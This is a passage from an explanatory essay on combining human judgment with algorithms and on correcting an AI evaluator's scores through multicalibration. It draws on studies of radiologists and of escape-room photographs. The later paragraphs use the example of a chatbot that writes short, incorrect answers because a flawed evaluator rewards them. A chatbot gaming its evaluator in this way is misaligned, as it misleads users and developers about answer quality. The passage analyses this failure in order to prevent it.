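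Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing how well eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists detected a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all patients, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But for 148 patients, or 29.6%, every algorithm predicted a collapsed lung. Among these patients, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of those who didn't have one, but missed 7% to 27% of those who did. They conclude that human judgment can improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

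The published rates fit a group of 148 patients, of whom 106 had the condition and 42 didn't. The algorithms said yes for all of them, so they were right for 106. Two of the radiologists were right for 107 and the third for only 97. The radiologists look better on the paper's measure, a form of correlation, because a constant answer scores zero on it. Their opinions were still informative. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, compared with 49% when that radiologist said no. A hospital could use that opinion to decide when to order further tests, but it would gain almost nothing by letting the radiologist overrule the algorithms.

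The X-ray study also isn't evidence of private information, because the radiologists saw only the image that the algorithms saw, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of five other radiologists looking at it. The eight algorithms had failed to extract something in the picture that a better algorithm might find. The paper's definition covers both explanations. An expert may beat a class of only eight algorithms through skill, but if the class contains everything that an efficient program could compute, only information missing from the inputs can explain the expert's success. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up, develops the same framework for deciding when to use human feedback.

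The paper's other experiment is closer to a case in which the algorithm lacks information that humans have. People looked at photographs of groups and guessed which ones had solved an escape-room puzzle. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Human guesses still helped to predict success among groups that the algorithm had scored similarly.

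Experts who can overrule an algorithm change which cases its predictions matter for. If a physician ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, the score's errors on everyone else matter more. Alur and colleagues prove that suitable multicalibration makes one set of predictions nearly optimal for all such users, if simple rules describe when each user follows the algorithm. The guarantee weakens as a user follows the algorithm less often.

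### Adding the missing information

Dwork and colleagues anticipated that an evaluator's inputs might lack necessary information. A person's genome is detailed enough to identify almost anyone, but it doesn't reveal whether they will repay a loan. No distinguisher, however powerful, can detect errors that depend on facts missing from an item's description.

The proposed remedy is to add those facts and continue correcting the existing scores. The builder collects new outcomes with the richer descriptions and adds distinguishers that use the new information. In the hospital study, a nurse could record whether each patient takes blood thinners. Repeating the swap test with ten facts instead of nine would then show whether the physicians still knew something more.

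A single correction can greatly improve an evaluator. Suppose a fact-checker's results become available for every answer in the hidden-feature example. The distinguisher that outputs 1 when the verdict is right has an advantage of 0.42 against the graded evaluator. The update algorithm therefore adds 0.42 to the score of every correct answer and subtracts 0.42 from the score of every incorrect one, keeping every score between 0 and 1.

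| Answers | Old score | New score | Humans approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.7 | 1 | 100% |
| Short, incorrect | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0% |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Long, incorrect | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

The average squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.21 to about 0.02. For the chatbot that writes only short, incorrect answers, the predicted approval rate falls from 70% to 28%.

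Dwork and colleagues argue that new information can't force large changes indefinitely, because the limit on corrections covers old and new facts together. With the limit of 1/(4ε²), new facts can expose an advantage above 0.2 at most six times, however many facts people add. The limit doesn't account for the work each addition requires. The builder needs fresh human verdicts every time, and someone then has to supply the new fact for every item the evaluator scores. If only an expert can supply it, automation saves much less work.

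The limit also applies only while the population stays the same, because it depends on the average squared distance over that population's items. When the chatbot switches to short, incorrect answers, the graded evaluator's squared distance rises from 0.21 to 0.49 even though its scores stay the same. If a developer repeatedly corrects the evaluator and retrains the chatbot against it, each round may produce a new population, and the count of remaining corrections then starts again. Farina and Perdomo's method handles items chosen by an adversary, but it needs a human verdict after every prediction.
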